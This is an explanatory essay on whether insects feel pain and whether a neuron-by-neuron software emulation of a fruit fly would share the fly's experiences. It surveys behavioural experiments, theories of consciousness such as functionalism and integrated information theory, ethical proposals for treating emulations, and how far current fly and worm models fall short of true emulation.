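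Cruse and Schilling also cite an experiment on people. Participants learnt to press a button when a single square appeared on a screen, but not when a pair of squares appeared, one on either side of that position. The experimenters then showed the single square for about 30 milliseconds, followed by the pair for longer. Participants pressed the button but reported seeing only the pair, so their brains had detected the single square and triggered the trained response without any reported experience of it.

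The button experiment is good evidence that a function can run without experience in a creature that is certainly conscious, but it involves one simple, practised response. Klein and Barron's claim is about animals that weigh several needs and several possible actions, and the experiment doesn't test whether people can do that unconsciously.

Cruse and Schilling's other objection is that bees and ants may not need a unified model of space. Simulations with separate, fairly simple memories can reproduce much of their navigation. Other researchers think bees do combine their information in a common frame of reference. The 2025 version of Klein and Barron's theory makes the objection less damaging, because the common framework no longer has to be a map. That change also makes the theory harder to test, since it is easier to show that an insect lacks a map than that it lacks any common framework.

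### What flies do when something threatens or injures them

Matilda Gibbons and colleagues took a different approach in a 2022 review, *Can insects feel pain?* They didn't assume a theory of consciousness. Instead they used eight criteria that a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch had developed for crabs and octopuses:

1. The animal has nociceptors, sensory neurons that respond to harmful stimuli.
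2. Its brain has regions that combine information from different sources.
3. Signals from the nociceptors reach those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or similar chemicals in its own body change its responses to harm.
5. It weighs avoiding harm against other goals.
6. It protects injuries in flexible ways, for example by tending a wound.
7. It learns about harmful stimuli in ways that go beyond simply becoming more or less responsive.
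8. It values painkillers more when it is injured.

Adult flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites met six of the eight criteria, which counts as strong evidence of pain under the framework. That is one more than the review reports for crabs and their relatives, which British animal welfare law already covers. Fly larvae met fewer criteria than adult flies. The review found no good evidence that any insect fails a criterion, so an unmet criterion usually means that nobody has done a suitable experiment.

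No single criterion can separate feeling from unfelt processing. The first three describe anatomy, and Key and colleagues accept that flies have most of that anatomy but deny that it produces pain. People can also learn some associations without being aware of them. The results of the fly experiments could similarly be explained by unfelt processing.

William Gibson, David Anderson and colleagues (2015) tested whether a threat puts flies into a lasting state or merely triggers a series of reflexes. They passed a shadow repeatedly over flies in an enclosed arena. The flies ran faster and jumped, and a few froze. More shadows produced stronger responses, which continued after the shadows stopped. The shadows also drove hungry flies off their food, and the flies returned only after a delay, which was longer after more shadows.

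Fear in people also builds up, lasts, and spreads to other activities. But Gibson and colleagues claimed only that the flies had an internal state with some of the properties of emotion. One number could produce the delay. Let each shadow add to a quantity $E$, which then leaks away over time, like the voltage in the simple neuron models. If the fly returns to its food when $E$ falls to a threshold $\theta$, the delay is

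$$t = \tau \ln\!\left(\frac{E_0}{\theta}\right)$$

where $E_0$ is the level after the last shadow and $\tau$ sets the rate of decay. Take a threshold of 1, a $\tau$ of 20 seconds, and shadows that each add 2. After one shadow the fly stays away for about 14 seconds, and after four in quick succession for about 42. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a lasting, graded response doesn't require much machinery.

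Injury can change a fly's behaviour for much longer. Khuong and colleagues (2019) cut one leg off flies, let the wounds heal, and then placed the flies on a warm surface. The injured flies tried to escape from temperatures that intact flies mostly tolerated. The researchers traced the change to the nerve cord, where the injury had caused neurons that normally inhibit the escape circuit to die. Blocking this cell death prevented the oversensitivity, and weakening the inhibition in uninjured flies caused it.

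People with nerve damage can become similarly oversensitive, and they feel pain. Khuong and colleagues described their result as chronic pain in the fly, but Key and colleagues say this confuses pain with nociception, the detection of harm. The criticism is justified here because the loss of inhibitory neurons explains why the escape circuit responds more easily, whether or not the fly feels anything. A fly's nerve cord can also do a great deal without the brain. A male decapitated while mating continues to copulate and then grooms himself normally.

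### Trading heat for sugar

An experiment on bumblebees comes closer to what Klein and Barron consider important. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Gibbons and colleagues offered bees feeders marked by colour. Some contained a 40% sugar solution and were heated to 55°C, hot enough to be harmful. Others were unheated and contained between 10% and 40% sugar. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the unheated ones were just as sweet, but fed from the hot ones more often as the unheated ones became less sweet. They used the colours to decide, so the choice depended on memory and not only on how strongly their heat sensors responded.

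A simple sum can explain this, although a reflex can't. If each percentage point of sugar adds 1 point to the bee's score for a feeder and heat subtracts 15, the hot feeder with 40% sugar scores 40 − 15 = 25. The bee should then prefer it to an unheated feeder with 10% or 20% sugar, but not to one with 30% or 40%. A little randomness in each choice would produce the gradual shift that Gibbons and colleagues saw.

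This is a problem under Klein and Barron's own theory, because they deny that adding up points is enough for experience. Worms also make similar trade-offs. Ghosh and colleagues reported in 2016 that hungry worms are more willing than well-fed ones to cross a harmful, highly concentrated solution to reach the smell of food. So anyone who treats the bees' choices as strong evidence of pain should take the worm more seriously than Klein and Barron do. A better experiment would give insects a problem that no fixed set of points can solve.

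Such choices do show that an insect's brain can override its response to harm. Baran, Obidziński and Hohol (2025), in *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions*, compare this with the way people suppress an automatic reaction. In another of their examples, crickets were placed on a hot floor with one cool spot. Stressed crickets normally cling to the walls, but over repeated trials these learnt to search the open floor instead. Baran and colleagues caution that a specialised routine could look equally flexible, and suggest checking for signs of general control, such as a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

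How much this evidence adds depends on how likely each result would be if insects felt nothing. Suppose someone is initially 20% confident that flies feel pain, and thinks they would have a 90% chance of meeting a given criterion if they do and a 60% chance if they don't. Meeting the criterion multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the confidence to about 27%. Meeting six independent criteria of that strength would raise it to 74%. But the criteria overlap, since an animal with nociceptors wired to its learning centres will probably also learn to avoid harm. If the six provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the confidence rises to only 36%. These numbers are invented, and people who disagree about insects would choose different ones, so the total of six out of eight criteria can't be read as a probability that flies feel pain.

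### The New York Declaration and the reviews that followed

In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers released the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. According to the declaration, there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. The declaration also calls it irresponsible to ignore such a possibility in decisions that affect the animal.

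The declaration doesn't state that insects are conscious, or even that they probably are. It gives no figure for the possibility, doesn't single out pain, and doesn't require signatories to accept a particular theory. Its wording on insects differs considerably from that of the Cambridge Declaration of 2012, which named mammals, birds and octopuses but not insects. The newer declaration is a judgement about existing evidence, not a new finding.

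Klein and Barron think such a judgement is incomplete without a theory. The declaration relies on collecting behavioural signs of consciousness, which can suggest that insects are conscious but not how or why. Signs that work for mammals may also mislead in a short-lived animal with a hard outer skeleton. Klein and Barron had already argued in 2016 that no behaviour would be enough by itself to show consciousness, and gave a honeybee experiment as an example. The bees could leave a trial or choose between two patterns, getting sugar for a right choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one. They left more often when the choice was hard, as if they knew they were unsure, but they might just leave whenever neither pattern attracts them more.

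A 2025 review, *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, gathers evidence from behaviour and the brain on five subjects, which Queen Mary University of London's *Do insects experience consciousness?* lists as emotion-like states, selfhood, prediction, attention and sleep. According to the review, no single line of research formally demonstrates consciousness, but together they would make a stronger case, ideally if researchers found all of them in one species. At present the evidence is spread across species. The trade-off between heat and sugar comes from bumblebees, the hot-floor experiment from crickets, and the complete wiring diagrams from fruit flies.

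## Would a faithful emulation have whatever the fly has?

Someone who doubts that flies feel anything can still ask whether a perfect copy of a fly would feel the same as the original. Suppose engineers wrote a program that reproduces every process in one particular fly's nervous system that affects its behavior. The program runs on an ordinary computer and controls a virtual body in a virtual world, where it feeds, courts and flees just as the original would. Nobody has built anything like this, but imagining it sets aside doubts about accuracy and leaves only the disagreement about what experience depends on.

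### Replacing a fly's neurons one at a time

Functionalists think experience depends only on how a system is organised. The philosopher David Chalmers made the best-known argument for this in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or sugar tastes.

Chalmers describes a system's organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules that determine each one's next state:

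$$s_i(t+1) = f_i\big(s_1(t),\dots,s_n(t),\ \text{inputs}(t)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the state of component $i$ and $f_i$ is its rule. Two systems with the same number of components and the same rules have the same organisation, whether they are made of neurons or silicon chips. The description has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers argues that two systems with the same organisation at this level of detail have the same experiences when they are in matching states. He accepts that people can imagine an unconscious copy of a conscious being, but thinks the laws of nature don't allow one.

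To defend this, he supposes that a silicon copy of his own brain would feel nothing, and tries to show that something absurd follows. In his thought experiment, he watches a noisy basketball game while surgeons replace his neurons one by one with silicon chips. Each chip responds to signals exactly as the old neuron did, so he goes on talking and behaving as before. If the all-silicon version feels nothing, his experience must disappear during the replacement.

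The experience might vanish all at once, but then swapping a single neuron could switch a rich experience on and off, and Chalmers knows of no law of nature with a jump like that. Or it might fade. Halfway through the replacement, Chalmers's patient, Joe, would see a tepid pink where the players' shirts are bright red. He would still say and believe that the shirts looked bright red, because everything in his brain works as it did before. He would be rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience wouldn't fade at all.

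The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises that he is going blind but hears his own voice describing a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's brain could hold this new belief. His remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when he believed he could see, and Searle wouldn't want to say that the chips hold the belief.

The same operation on a male fly's central nervous system would take roughly 166,700 steps. A sudden disappearance of experience would be as strange in a fly as in a person, but gradual fading would not. If the taste of sugar grew fainter as the chips went in, the fly would not be mistaken about it, because it never judged how strong the taste was. The fading argument fails when applied directly to a fly because it relies on conscious beings being able to judge their own experiences reasonably well, and Chalmers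 claims this only for those with "the appropriate conceptual sophistication". Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, points out that a creature can have experiences without being able to judge that it has them.

Chalmers writes that a dog's experience of colour is less rich than a person's, and that its eyes and brain also distinguish fewer colours. Experience presumably dwindles in the same way from people back to trilobites, along with what the animals can do. If experience faded in the half-silicon fly, the fly could still tell apart everything it could before, which would break the usual link between experience and ability. But nobody has measured a dog's experience separately from its abilities, so the link is an assumption that a critic of functionalism needn't share.

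Arguing from people to flies is more promising. If chips can preserve a person's experience of red, it is hard to see why they couldn't preserve a fly's experience. A critic would have to say that human experience depends on organisation but a fly's depends on chemistry. Some theories do treat human experience as special, because they count a mental state as conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in it. But on those theories a fly probably has no experience, and its emulation would match it by having none either. So if the argument works for people, the fly poses no new problem for functionalism.

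A copy that felt something might still not feel what the fly feels, so Chalmers adds another thought experiment. He supposes that silicon produces different experiences, such as blue instead of red. Somewhere in the series there must then be two brains that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth in someone's head, next to the original, with a switch between them. Each flick of the switch would change the person's experience from red to blue or back, but the person would never notice. A fly couldn't be expected to notice such a change, so this argument also applies to flies only if its conclusion about people extends to them.

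### Is a half-silicon brain still a brain?

The human version has critics too. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, asks readers to suppose that an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity, just as water is H₂O rather than any clear, drinkable liquid. As chips replace Joe's neurons, the pattern continues, but it becomes less and less clear that it is still *brain* activity, because nothing fixes exactly how much living tissue a brain must contain. On this view, Joe has either his full original experience or none halfway through, rather than a dim one, and there is no definite fact about which.

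Mogensen compares this with writing "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" over and over in ever fainter pencil. The words fade, but the socks they describe stay bright yellow until there is nothing left to read. If experience were like that, Joe would never see pale pink and call it red.

This reply has a problem if the surgeons replace all of Joe's visual neurons first. It would then seem that he has gone blind without knowing it, which is the kind of mistake Chalmers finds incredible. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that each part of a conscious pattern is conscious only because it belongs to the whole, so vision can't disappear by itself. He calls relying on this assumption the greatest weakness of his reply. A defender of the biological view doesn't need the assumption for a fly, since a fly that lost its visual experience would hold no false belief about it.

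What counts as a component is also unclear. A single neuron helps a worm steer towards a smell. According to Birch, one part of that neuron's long branch tracks the position of the worm's swinging head, another part tracks the strength of the smell, and the cell combines the two. A chip that gave the neuron only one overall level of activity would miss this. Birch told the podcast 80,000 Hours that functionalists disagree about how much of this detail matters. Some think reproducing the general type of computation would be enough for experience, and others think a copy must include every process inside the cells. The perfect emulation passes either test, because it reproduces whatever affects behaviour.

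Even if all this succeeds, replacement produces a fly with a chip in place of each neuron, whereas a computer running an emulation works through the neurons in batches and keeps their states as numbers in memory. Chalmers covers this case by imagining that tiny people do the neurons' jobs instead of chips. They gradually take over one another's neurons, keeping a written record of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. Chalmers thinks that if the organisation is still there, even as marks on paper, the experience is too, though it doesn't belong to the person doing the writing. Many people who accept that a fly with chips for neurons could have experiences will doubt this. Yet a functionalist needs something like this step before concluding that a program on an ordinary computer could feel anything.

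### Solving the problem in the right way

Phenomenal interface theory traces experience to the way an animal works out what its options are worth. Klein and Barron call it a form of "realizer functionalism". An ordinary functionalist would say that a creature is hungry if some state in it does the job of hunger. A realizer functionalist identifies hunger with whatever actually does that job, which in the animals we know is activity in neurons.

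The word "gene" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean whatever passes on inherited traits, or the stretches of DNA that turned out to do so. An alien that passed on its traits through a different molecule would have genes only in the first sense.

Klein and Barron care about how a problem is solved, so a machine doesn't qualify merely by solving the same problem as a foraging bee. Their example is deep reinforcement learning, which also estimates the value of possible actions. In most of these systems signals flow in one direction, while the insect's circuits loop back on themselves, and Klein and Barron think the artificial systems need far more computation for the same result.

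They still leave open whether something non-biological could have experiences. Nobody has worked out $\pi$, the function that assigns values to an animal's possible actions, so nobody can check whether a machine computes it. But they expect the right description of $\pi$ to be about information processing, and if so, the theory isn't limited to living things. They add that no existing machine is guaranteed to compute $\pi$, and that it isn't obvious any plausible extension of one would.

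That caution makes sense for a robot that engineers designed from scratch, but less for an emulated fly. The right description of $\pi$ has to cover people and flies, whose brains have very different circuits. The emulation's processing resembles a fly's far more than a person's does. To exclude the emulation, the description would have to mention something that people and flies share and the emulation lacks, such as living cells, so it would no longer be about information processing alone. If Klein and Barron are right about flies and about the kind of description $\pi$ needs, they should therefore accept that the emulated fly has experiences too.

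### The same computation on different hardware

Integrated information theory (IIT) leads to the opposite conclusion. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed it, and his colleague Christof Koch is a prominent supporter. According to IIT, experience depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. A number called $\Phi$ (phi) measures how much the whole system constrains its own past and future beyond what its parts do separately. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that IIT, unlike functionalism, concerns "what the physical system can do to itself" rather than the abstract computation it carries out.

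The real calculation of $\Phi$ is long, but a simplified version shows how hardware can make a difference. Divide a system into two parts and calculate

$$\varphi = I_{\text{whole}} - (I_{\text{part 1}} + I_{\text{part 2}})$$

where $I$ is the number of bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions, that the present state provides about the next one. Assume that every present state is equally likely, and use the division that gives the lowest $\varphi$.

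A simple computation swaps two values over and over, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and then (1, 0) again. On brain-like hardware, it could consist of two switches, A and B, each wired to copy the other. If you know the state of both switches, you know both next states, which is 2 bits. Knowing only A's state gives you no information about its next state, because that depends on B. The same is true of B. So $\varphi = 2 - (0 + 0) = 2$.

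An ordinary computer would keep the two values in memory cells, M1 and M2, and use a spare cell, T, to swap them:

| Step | What the computer does | Cell that can be separated without losing anything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies M1 into T | M2 |
| 2 | Copies M2 into M1 | T |
| 3 | Copies T into M2 | M1 |

In step 1, M2 keeps its value, so it provides 1 bit about its own future. M1 provides 1 bit about the future of M1 and T together. The whole system provides 2 bits, because T's old value is lost, and $\varphi = 2 - (1 + 1) = 0$. The same calculation gives zero for the other two steps. The computer has carried out the same swap, but at every step its memory can be divided into parts that together provide as much information as the whole.

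The example leaves out the circuits that decide which cell to copy. It also looks only at single steps. Over a complete cycle of three steps, M1 and M2 swap values just as the switches do, and would score 2. IIT uses the timescale on which $\Phi$ is highest, so the result for a real computer depends on which timescale that is. Tononi and Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), suspect that it is the very fast timescale of the computer's clock. On that timescale, they expect the machine to break up into many tiny systems with low $\Phi$, partly because each element in a digital circuit connects to only a few others, while a brain cell may connect to thousands. They did not present a calculation for a real machine.

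If they are right, the program a computer runs makes no difference to whether it is conscious. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that this would hold even for a flawless simulation of a human brain. Tononi and Koch compare it to a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. On their view, an emulated fly would feel nothing on an ordinary computer, however well it behaved.

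According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. A fly with a chip in place of each neuron might therefore keep its experience, provided the chips physically affect one another as the neurons did. Chips sold as brain-like don't necessarily meet that condition. Intel's Loihi 2, which researchers have used to run the FlyWire map, is designed for simulating neurons, but each of its cores updates many simulated neurons in turn.

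Critics of IIT have used the fact that a system has a $\Phi$ of zero if signals only move forward through it. The swapping switches A and B have a forward-only equivalent, made of eleven pairs of switches in a row, with each pair passing its values, crossed over, to the next. It produces the same ten swaps, but no switch affects anything that affects it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws the general conclusion that an unconscious forward-only system could match any behaviour of a conscious, looping one.

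Critics conclude that no experiment on behaviour could support IIT, because a conscious system and its unconscious double would pass and fail the same tests. A person's double would even describe feelings in the same words. Defenders accept this and reply, in the words of *What we are is more than what we do*, that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing". Their position is consistent, but it makes the theory very hard to test on a fly, because the evidence for insect experience comes largely from what insects do, and an emulation would do the same things.

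### Does experience need living matter?

Searle also rejected the idea that running the right program is enough. In his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs", he remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. He thought that brains produce consciousness through their particular biological powers, much as stomachs digest food, and that a simulated brain doesn't think or feel, just as a simulated stomach doesn't digest anything.

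Functionalists reply that whether a simulation reproduces the real thing depends on what is being simulated. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated pocket calculator really does add, and a program that imitates a chess player really plays chess. To show that a simulation can't reproduce experience, Searle would need a separate reason for thinking experience is more like wetness than like addition.

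The neuroscientist Anil Seth has tried to supply one. In "The Mythology of Conscious AI", an essay that won the 2025 Berggruen Prize, he argues that consciousness is a property of living systems and not of computation. Besides passing signals, neurons take in fuel, repair themselves and keep themselves alive, and Seth doesn't think this work can be separated from their signalling the way software can be separated from a computer. He therefore thinks a perfect silicon substitute for a neuron is impossible, and rejects the replacement argument at its first step.

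The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith reached a related view in "Mind, Matter, and Metabolism" (2016). He doubts that a very different material could have the same detailed organisation as living things, whose chemistry takes place among molecules that constantly jostle one another in water. Mogensen also cites a 2022 paper by Rosa Cao on how hard it is to get a silicon part to interact properly with the living neurons around it. Chalmers's answer to all such doubts is that if silicon can't copy what neurons do, there is no silicon copy that could be a counterexample to his principle.

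These practical obstacles matter less for the emulated fly than they seem to. Its simulated neurons exchange simulated chemicals only with one another, so they don't have to work alongside living cells. If a neuron's fuel supply changes how it fires, an accurate program includes that effect. A critic who grants that the emulation is perfect has to say that living matter contributes something to experience that doesn't affect the fly's behavior.

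Functionalists find it odd that consciousness would require an ingredient that makes no difference to behaviour, because natural selection acts on what animals do. Seth can answer that the ingredient, metabolism, is useful to a real fly because it keeps the animal alive. A computer can produce the same behaviour using numbers that represent the fly's fuel, without burning that fuel.

Catherine Wilson, in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, takes this kind of view and argues that experience is widespread in living nature, including in worms and insects, but absent outside it. On her view, even the 302-neuron worm has a better claim to experience than a perfect emulation of a fly. Klein and Barron, by contrast, deny that the worm has experience but allow that machines might.

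Every creature we have good reason to consider conscious is alive, which counts in favour of the biological view. But they all also have nervous systems with a complicated organisation, so we can't tell from these examples whether life or organisation is what matters. An emulation would be the first clear case of that organisation without life, but nobody knows how to check whether it feels anything.

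### What if the virtual fly can't starve?

In a living fly, hunger signals a threat to the neurons that register it, which eventually fail if the fly doesn't eat. A developer can give a virtual fly an energy level that falls as it walks and rises as it eats. When the level is low, simulated hormones can make the smell of sugar more attractive, and when the level reaches zero, the program can end the run. But the computer has power whether or not the virtual fly eats, and the developer can restart the fly from a saved copy.

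Some people think feelings exist because an organism is always at risk of falling apart and has to act to prevent it. To them, the virtual fly's hunger will look like a number with a label. They might think hunger requires real stakes, or they might think it requires living cells. Suppose the same emulation runs on a processor inside a small robot, which stops for good, with no saved copy, if it doesn't recharge its battery. The robot's survival is at stake, but it has no metabolism. Someone who thinks the robot could feel hunger and the virtual fly couldn't believes that real stakes matter, while someone who denies it to both probably believes that feeling requires living cells.

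Human experience gives some reason to doubt that feelings require real stakes at the time. A patient fed entirely through a drip is in no danger of starving but may still feel hungry, and a nightmare can terrify someone who is safe in bed. In both cases the feeling depends on what the brain registers, not on the actual danger. However, both people have living brains, which evolved in ancestors who faced real hunger and danger. The examples suggest that a virtual threat could frighten a creature capable of fear, but they can't show that an emulation has that capacity.

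On Klein and Barron's theory, the virtual body matters in a more practical way, because bodily state is one of the inputs to $\pi$. If the virtual fly's stomach is always half full and its hormones never change, even a perfect copy of a fly's brain will receive an input that no living fly receives for long. The theory seems to require a body detailed enough to supply changing needs, which could be simulated.

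The verdicts differ most clearly when the emulation is set beside the fly with a chip for each neuron:

| View | Emulation on an ordinary computer | Fly with a chip for each neuron | Premise it turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism, as Chalmers defends it | Has whatever the fly has | Has whatever the fly has | Detailed organisation alone determines experience |
| Phenomenal interface theory | Open, but probably has it if the virtual body has realistic needs | Open, but probably has it | The function $\pi$ is a kind of information processing |
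| Integrated information theory | Lacks the fly's experience | Could have it, if the chips affect one another as the neurons did | Experience depends on physical cause and effect in the hardware |
| Biological views | Feels nothing | Feels nothing | Experience requires living matter |

### How to treat an emulated fly in the meantime

Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging the treatment of virtual animals without settling these questions. He told Gizmodo that it may be best to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental processes" as the animal it copies. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he argues that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, then pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail expresses the same cruel impulse.

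Sandberg's rule doesn't require anyone to choose between the theories in the table. It would make a considerable difference for emulated mice, since many countries regulate experiments on real ones. It would do much less for emulated flies, because laboratories can generally experiment on fruit flies without ethical approval. If researchers may cut a leg off a living fly, the rule gives them no reason to avoid doing the same to an emulated one. People would have to treat real flies better before the rule could protect emulated ones.

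In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch starts with the evidence on whether a system is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if its sentience is a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known about the system to design precautions. He counts adult insects as candidates, but puts nematode worms and insect larvae in a lower category, "investigation priorities", which need more research before anyone could say what precautions would help.

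Birch applies these categories to emulations. A complete emulation of *C. elegans* would not be a candidate for sentience, because the worm isn't one. An emulated insect would be, if it showed the behaviour that made people take the living insect's sentience seriously. Birch accepts that sentience might depend on processes too small to affect behaviour, in which case the emulation would lack it, but he thinks it would be wrong to gamble on that. He also warns that people will find an emulated insect easy to dismiss, because it can't talk and won't seem clever.

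A language model has learnt from a vast amount of human writing about feelings, so it can produce convincing signs of sentience whether or not it feels anything. Birch calls this the gaming problem. He thinks it doesn't arise for neuron-by-neuron emulations of animals, because a copied fly brain contains no information about what people find persuasive.

That is right for the perfect emulation, but not for every virtual fly. Birch notes that a system's designer can also game the criteria. If developers train a controller until its movements match those of filmed flies, including some nursing an injury, the virtual fly's wound-tending reflects its training and is very little evidence of pain. Behaviour is good evidence only if it comes from the copied nervous system.

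In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Birch said that sentience is more likely in the living animal than in its software emulation. This follows from the way the two uncertainties combine:

$$P(\text{emulation feels}) = P(\text{fly feels}) \times P(\text{emulation matches the fly, if the fly feels})$$

The formula assumes that an emulation of an unfeeling fly would feel nothing. Someone who gives flies a 30% chance of feeling pain, and the emulation a 50% chance of feeling it if flies do, should multiply the two and give the emulation a 15% chance. The figures are only illustrative, but under this assumption the emulation can never be more likely to feel pain than the fly.

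Even so, the total risk could be larger, because a laboratory can copy an emulation thousands of times, or save it during a painful stimulus and rerun that moment repeatedly. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who shares this concern, has called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. Birch thinks the word "knowingly" makes the ban hard to apply. Few researchers believe they are about to create sentience, so the ban would cover almost nobody if read strictly. If it also covered researchers who are careless about the risk, it might stop a large part of AI research.

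Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, favour delaying the creation of AI systems that deserve moral consideration until the ethical problems are resolved. Their main example is Emma, an emulated human whose makers deceive her, erase her memories and frighten her out of unwanted thoughts. Fewer of these wrongs would apply to a fly, because it has no beliefs about its makers for them to manipulate, but causing it pain would still be wrong if it can feel pain.

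Birch prefers licences to a ban. Companies whose work carries even a small risk of creating a sentience candidate would have to follow a code of practice that includes being open about what they are doing. He wants such rules in place before the technology seems to need them, because laws change slowly. But he thinks outlawing brain emulation would be a mistake, since emulated animals could one day replace living ones in many experiments.

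Whether that would reduce suffering depends partly on how many experiments the laboratories then run. Using the figures above, and assuming equally intense pain, two experiments on emulated flies carry the same expected harm as one on a living fly. Because copies cost little, a laboratory might well run far more than two for each experiment it would have run on a living fly.

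## How close are today's virtual flies and worms to a faithful emulation?

No existing model of a fly or a worm is a faithful emulation, and the fly models lack most of the features that the argument for insect experience relies on. The most detailed worm model includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, though it gives each one its own shape and ion channels. The fly models include nearly every neuron but treat them as almost identical.

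### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, put the difference between simulation and emulation into symbols. Suppose a brain has an internal state $x$, receives inputs $I$ and produces outputs $O$:

$$x(t+1) = f\big(I(t),\,x(t)\big) \qquad\qquad O(t) = g\big(x(t)\big)$$

A model simulates the brain if it produces nearly the same outputs from the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if its internal state also changes according to the same rule, $f$. A model with a different rule may match the brain's outputs for every input tested so far but not for a new one.

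An emulation can't match the original exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences between two runs keep growing. Real brains also work despite being noisy. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated fly would then only need to behave as the original might have, rather than exactly as it did.

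How much the state $x$ has to include is a separate question. The roadmap lists eleven levels, each more detailed than the last:

| Level | What the model represents | Current models that come closest |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Information-processing modules, or brain regions and the links between them | |
| 3 | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | The Lappalainen visual model, the walking-rhythm model by Pugliese and colleagues |
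| 4 | Spikes, each neuron's firing properties, and synapses whose state changes | The Shiu model and Eon's fly, in part |
| 5 | Ion channels, voltages within the cell, ion concentrations and modulation | BAAIWorm and the most detailed version of c302, in part |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | None |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active | None |
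| 8–9 | The states of protein complexes and their positions in the cell | None |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, then quantum interactions | None |

A model can leave out finer levels of detail only if they don't affect what happens at the level it simulates. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, so a program can emulate an old machine by copying how it processes bits, without simulating the currents in its chips. In turbulent water, small eddies affect large ones, so there is no such separation. If brains had no scale separation at any level, nobody could emulate one.

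In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants thought that emulating a human brain would require a model somewhere between levels 4 and 6. Two thought that elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Experiments on worms and flies similarly suggest that modeling spikes and synapses alone won't be enough. The worm has fast neuropeptides, and the effect of the fly neuron Usnea on feeding seems to depend on a neuropeptide.

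The Shiu model doesn't fully reach level 4 either. Its neurons spike, but they all have the same firing properties, and its synapses never change in strength.

Zanichelli and colleagues set a stricter baseline for a minimal brain emulation. Such an emulation needs an accurate connectome, neurons from roughly the whole body, diverse cell types, and cells divided into compartments. Its connections must be able to grow and disappear, several systems of neuromodulators must interact, and its time steps must last microseconds or less. The Shiu model does well on wiring but scores at the bottom for neuromodulation and for changes in its connections. BAAIWorm meets the requirement for compartments, but it has only 136 neurons, 45% of the worm's total, and Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it has at least 90%.

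Some of these requirements may be excessive. The growth of new connections probably has little effect on what a fly does in the next minute. But it is harder to justify leaving out neuromodulation, which helps determine whether a fly that tastes sugar will eat.

Sandberg and Bostrom also rank models by what they achieve, not just by how detailed they are. The early steps are a complete scan and a database of the brain's parts, which the fly maps partly supply. The next is a "functional brain emulation", which has to produce a good range of a brain's basic activity, such as the patterns of sleep or wakefulness. The Shiu model hasn't reached this step, because it has no activity until someone stimulates it. The higher steps include a model that behaves like a typical member of the species and one that behaves like a particular individual. Sandberg and Bostrom add a "mind emulation", which would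 have the same kind of experiences as the original, but don't try to say how anyone could recognise one.

### What a fly emulation would have to get right

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) that most demonstrations measure how well a simulation performs a task, when they should measure how closely it corresponds to an animal. A robot that finds food faster than a fly does is a worse emulation, even though it is a better robot. An emulation's neurons should fire in the patterns and rhythms of a living fly's, including when the fly isn't doing anything in particular.

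One test is therefore to compare the model's activity with recordings. Chaos and noise rule out a spike-by-spike match, but researchers could record the same fly twice in the same situation and measure how much the two recordings differ. A good emulation's activity should differ from the fly's by no more than that. For now, researchers could apply the test to only part of the nervous system, because nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In the worm, they have recorded about half.

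The heading signal is a good place to start because biologists know what it should look like. Carboncopies asks whether a digital fly has the same compass dynamics as a living one, and *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay in the newsletter Preserving Hope, raises the same question about Eon's fly. When the virtual fly turns in the dark, the active patch should move around the ring and stay at its new position. It should also drift, as it does in a living fly, so a model that kept a perfect heading for an hour would fail the test.

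Researchers can also silence the same neurons in the model and in living flies and compare the effects. For example, the compass should stop following turns in the dark if the neurons that shift the patch are silenced. Researchers have already tested the Shiu model this way for feeding, with mixed results.

Behaviour in new situations is the hardest test to pass by accident. Carboncopies points out that Eon's fly meets one problem at a time, grooming when dust builds up and then eating when it reaches food. There may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment, so the video can't show whether the brain model is choosing between actions. It would be more revealing to put dust and sugar on the fly together, in different amounts, and compare its choices with those of living flies.

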